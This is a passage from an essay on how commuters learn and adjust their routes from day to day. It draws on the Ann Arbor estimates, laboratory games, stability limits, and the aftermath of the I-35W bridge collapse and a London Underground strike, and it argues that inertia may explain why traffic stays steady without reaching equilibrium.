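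A good fit also does not prove that drivers keep a running average. Wu and colleagues fitted the running-average model to choices they had generated with Smith's rule, and with enough data it still predicted later traffic reasonably well. In a laboratory game, the model explained most choices when people had to commit to a route at departure, but not when they learned about a delay on the way and could change their plans.

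The method can also compare people with language models. In a laboratory game with several kinds of player, GPT-4o gave the most recent trip more weight than people did, and GPT-3.5 gave it less. Wu and colleagues warn against generalizing from one game, but the result is a reason not to use language models in place of drivers in studies of oscillation.

Wu and colleagues based their Ann Arbor estimates on 66 weekdays in 2022. On one of the three trips they studied, from the university hospital to a motorway junction, the highway took 11.0 minutes on average and the local streets took 11.9. At the estimated weight of 0.024 on the newest day, an old belief loses half its influence in 28 working days, or nearly six weeks. The data are also consistent with slower learning. The researchers treated a weight below about 0.01 as practically no learning, and about 83% of the plausible values lie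 above that. When they allowed commuters to differ, nearly all had a weight below 0.1, and most had a sensitivity between 0.1 and 0.7 per minute.

These values are in minutes, so we could compare them with the stability limit if we knew how much a road slows down when drivers join it. Wu and colleagues take travel times as given and don't estimate this. We can instead calculate how steep congestion would have to be to cause a cycle. With the average estimates and two equal roads, the time difference would have to change by about 8.4 minutes when one per cent of drivers switched. On the example network it changes by 0.4 minutes. If everyone had a weight of 0.1 and a sensitivity of 0.7, the difference would still have to change by 1.1 minutes.

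Most laboratory estimates, like those of Ho and Camerer, are harder to transfer. Ye and colleagues' estimate applies to 268 people on a trip of more than two hours. *Day-to-day route choice in networks with different sets for choice* (2021) reports that, even within the laboratory, fitting the same model to different networks gave statistically different adjustment parameters, and that people switched more when they had more routes.

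The percentage of a small imbalance that drivers correct by the next day has no units, so it allows some comparison between cases. At 100%, drivers reach equilibrium overnight, and above 200% the swings grow.

| Drivers | Imbalance corrected by the next day |
|---|---|
| Ann Arbor, average estimates, on the example network | 12% |
| Ann Arbor, w = 0.1 and θ = 0.7, on the example network | 80% |
| Ye and colleagues' participants, on their own network | 70–100%, depending on which routes are out of balance |
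| Stability limit | 200% |

The estimates for Ye and colleagues' participants may partly reflect random choice, and the Ann Arbor estimates depend on the assumed network. None exceeds the limit.

### Traffic counts and a collapsed bridge

The stable traffic in the field studies that Bar-Gera and colleagues cite is good evidence against the large cycles in the models. Any traffic counter would record a road carrying 85% of drivers one day and 15% the next, but ordinary variation in demand would hide a cycle between 52% and 48%. In Ann Arbor, commuters in the sample stayed home on about 61% of weekdays, so the number of drivers on a road can change a lot without anyone changing routes.

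People can keep changing roads even when the number of cars on each road is stable. In Selten and colleagues' sessions, a quarter of the students changed roads in a typical round, but most of their moves cancelled out. Vehicle traces can show such changes, which don't appear in traffic counts.

Adjustment is easier to observe after a large disruption. On 1 August 2007 the I-35W bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis, which carried about 140,000 vehicle trips a day, collapsed. In *The traffic and behavioral effects of the I-35W Mississippi River bridge collapse*, Zhu, Levinson and colleagues tracked the response using road sensors, bus ridership and a survey. They found that the network took several weeks to settle again, while travellers kept learning and adjusting.

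This speed is consistent with gradual learning. Drivers with the average Ann Arbor estimates would need about 18 working days to remove 90% of an imbalance on the example network. The comparison is rough, since the cities and networks differ and a bridge collapse gives people more reason to look for new routes than a slow commute does. Traffic may also have become steady without reaching a Wardrop equilibrium.

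According to *Modeling the day‐to‐day traffic evolution process after an unexpected network disruption* (2012), nobody had tested models of daily adjustment against a disrupted network before the collapse, because there were no observations. Shen and colleagues write that drivers in that study's model predict future congestion only once and gradually forget the prediction. A driver who hears that a bridge has collapsed has good reason to think ahead, even if she would never do so on an ordinary day.

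*Route choice dynamics after a link restoration*, by Carrion and Levinson, studies commuters' day-to-day bridge choices around the opening of the replacement bridge on 18 September 2008. If traffic had been at equilibrium before the collapse, it should have returned to roughly the same pattern. But *Indifference bands for boundedly rational route switching* (2017) reports that the new bridge carried less traffic than the old one, although using it would have saved many travellers substantial time. A technical summary by Minnesota's transportation department also states that the reopening did not restore the traffic patterns that models had predicted. The researchers concluded that drivers respond differently to planned and unexpected disruptions.

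Part of the difference may have other causes. MnDOT mentions that a fourth lane on a stretch of I-94 shortened many commutes, so drivers in 2008 may have had better alternatives than before. But the fourth lane does not explain why people passed up time savings on the new bridge, and those missed savings are the more direct evidence that drivers had stopped short of equilibrium.

A strike that closed part of the London Underground in February 2014 produced similar evidence. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems compared commuters' trips before and after the strike and found that some who had been forced to try another route kept using it. They had apparently been taking a slower or less convenient route out of habit. The strike is weak evidence about oscillation, though, because crowding slows trains much less than traffic slows cars. If many people switch to a new line, it may become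 crowded, but it does not slow down enough to send them back.

### Calm without equilibrium

Traffic may be steady from day to day because drivers have found an equilibrium, or because few of them reconsider their routes. To tell which, we have to look at travel times or at how traffic responds to a change. At a Wardrop equilibrium, no driver could save time by switching routes alone, and on networks with a single equilibrium, traffic should return to it when a closed road reopens. Neither has to hold if traffic is steady only because few drivers reconsider.

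Suppose drivers on the example network switch roads only if it saves them more than four minutes. Every split between 40/60 and 60/40 is then a resting point. If road 1 carries 58% of drivers, it is 3.2 minutes slower than road 2, and nobody switches. If road 1 then closes for a year, everyone takes road 2. When it reopens, drivers return gradually, but only until the saving has shrunk to four minutes. Road 1 ends up with 40% of the traffic instead of 58%, although it is now the faster road. The Minneapolis bridge followed the same pattern, with less traffic than before even though drivers could have saved time by using it.

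This kind of inertia differs from slow learning because a driver who ignores small savings may never take a better route, while one who gives little weight to each new day will eventually notice it. Both reduce the number of people who switch at once, so either can prevent the oscillations in the models, but only slow learners who respond to every saving will also approach the equilibrium. The bridge and the strike suggest that indifference or lack of exploration matters too, and that some drivers miss savings that are not small.

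Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate how much commuters' choices fluctuate. Participants can switch routes with one click, make their next trip within half a minute, and have no old habit to break. On a road, a driver has to think about another route in advance, and the reward is uncertain. The calm rush hours that puzzled Bar-Gera and colleagues would also be easier to explain if most commuters rarely changed their plans. If few travellers react to a disturbed queue, the disturbance may grow too slowly for anyone to notice.

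Navigation apps could weaken this protection by comparing routes for the driver. The evidence so far does not show that information makes individuals switch routes more often. In a real-world experiment, van Essen, Thomas and colleagues found that travel information made people less likely to switch and more likely to take the shortest route (*The effect of travel time information on day-to-day route choice behaviour*). The students in Selten and colleagues' experiment also switched slightly less when they saw the travel times on both routes. But an experiment on individual choices can't show what would happen if every driver followed the same information at the same time.
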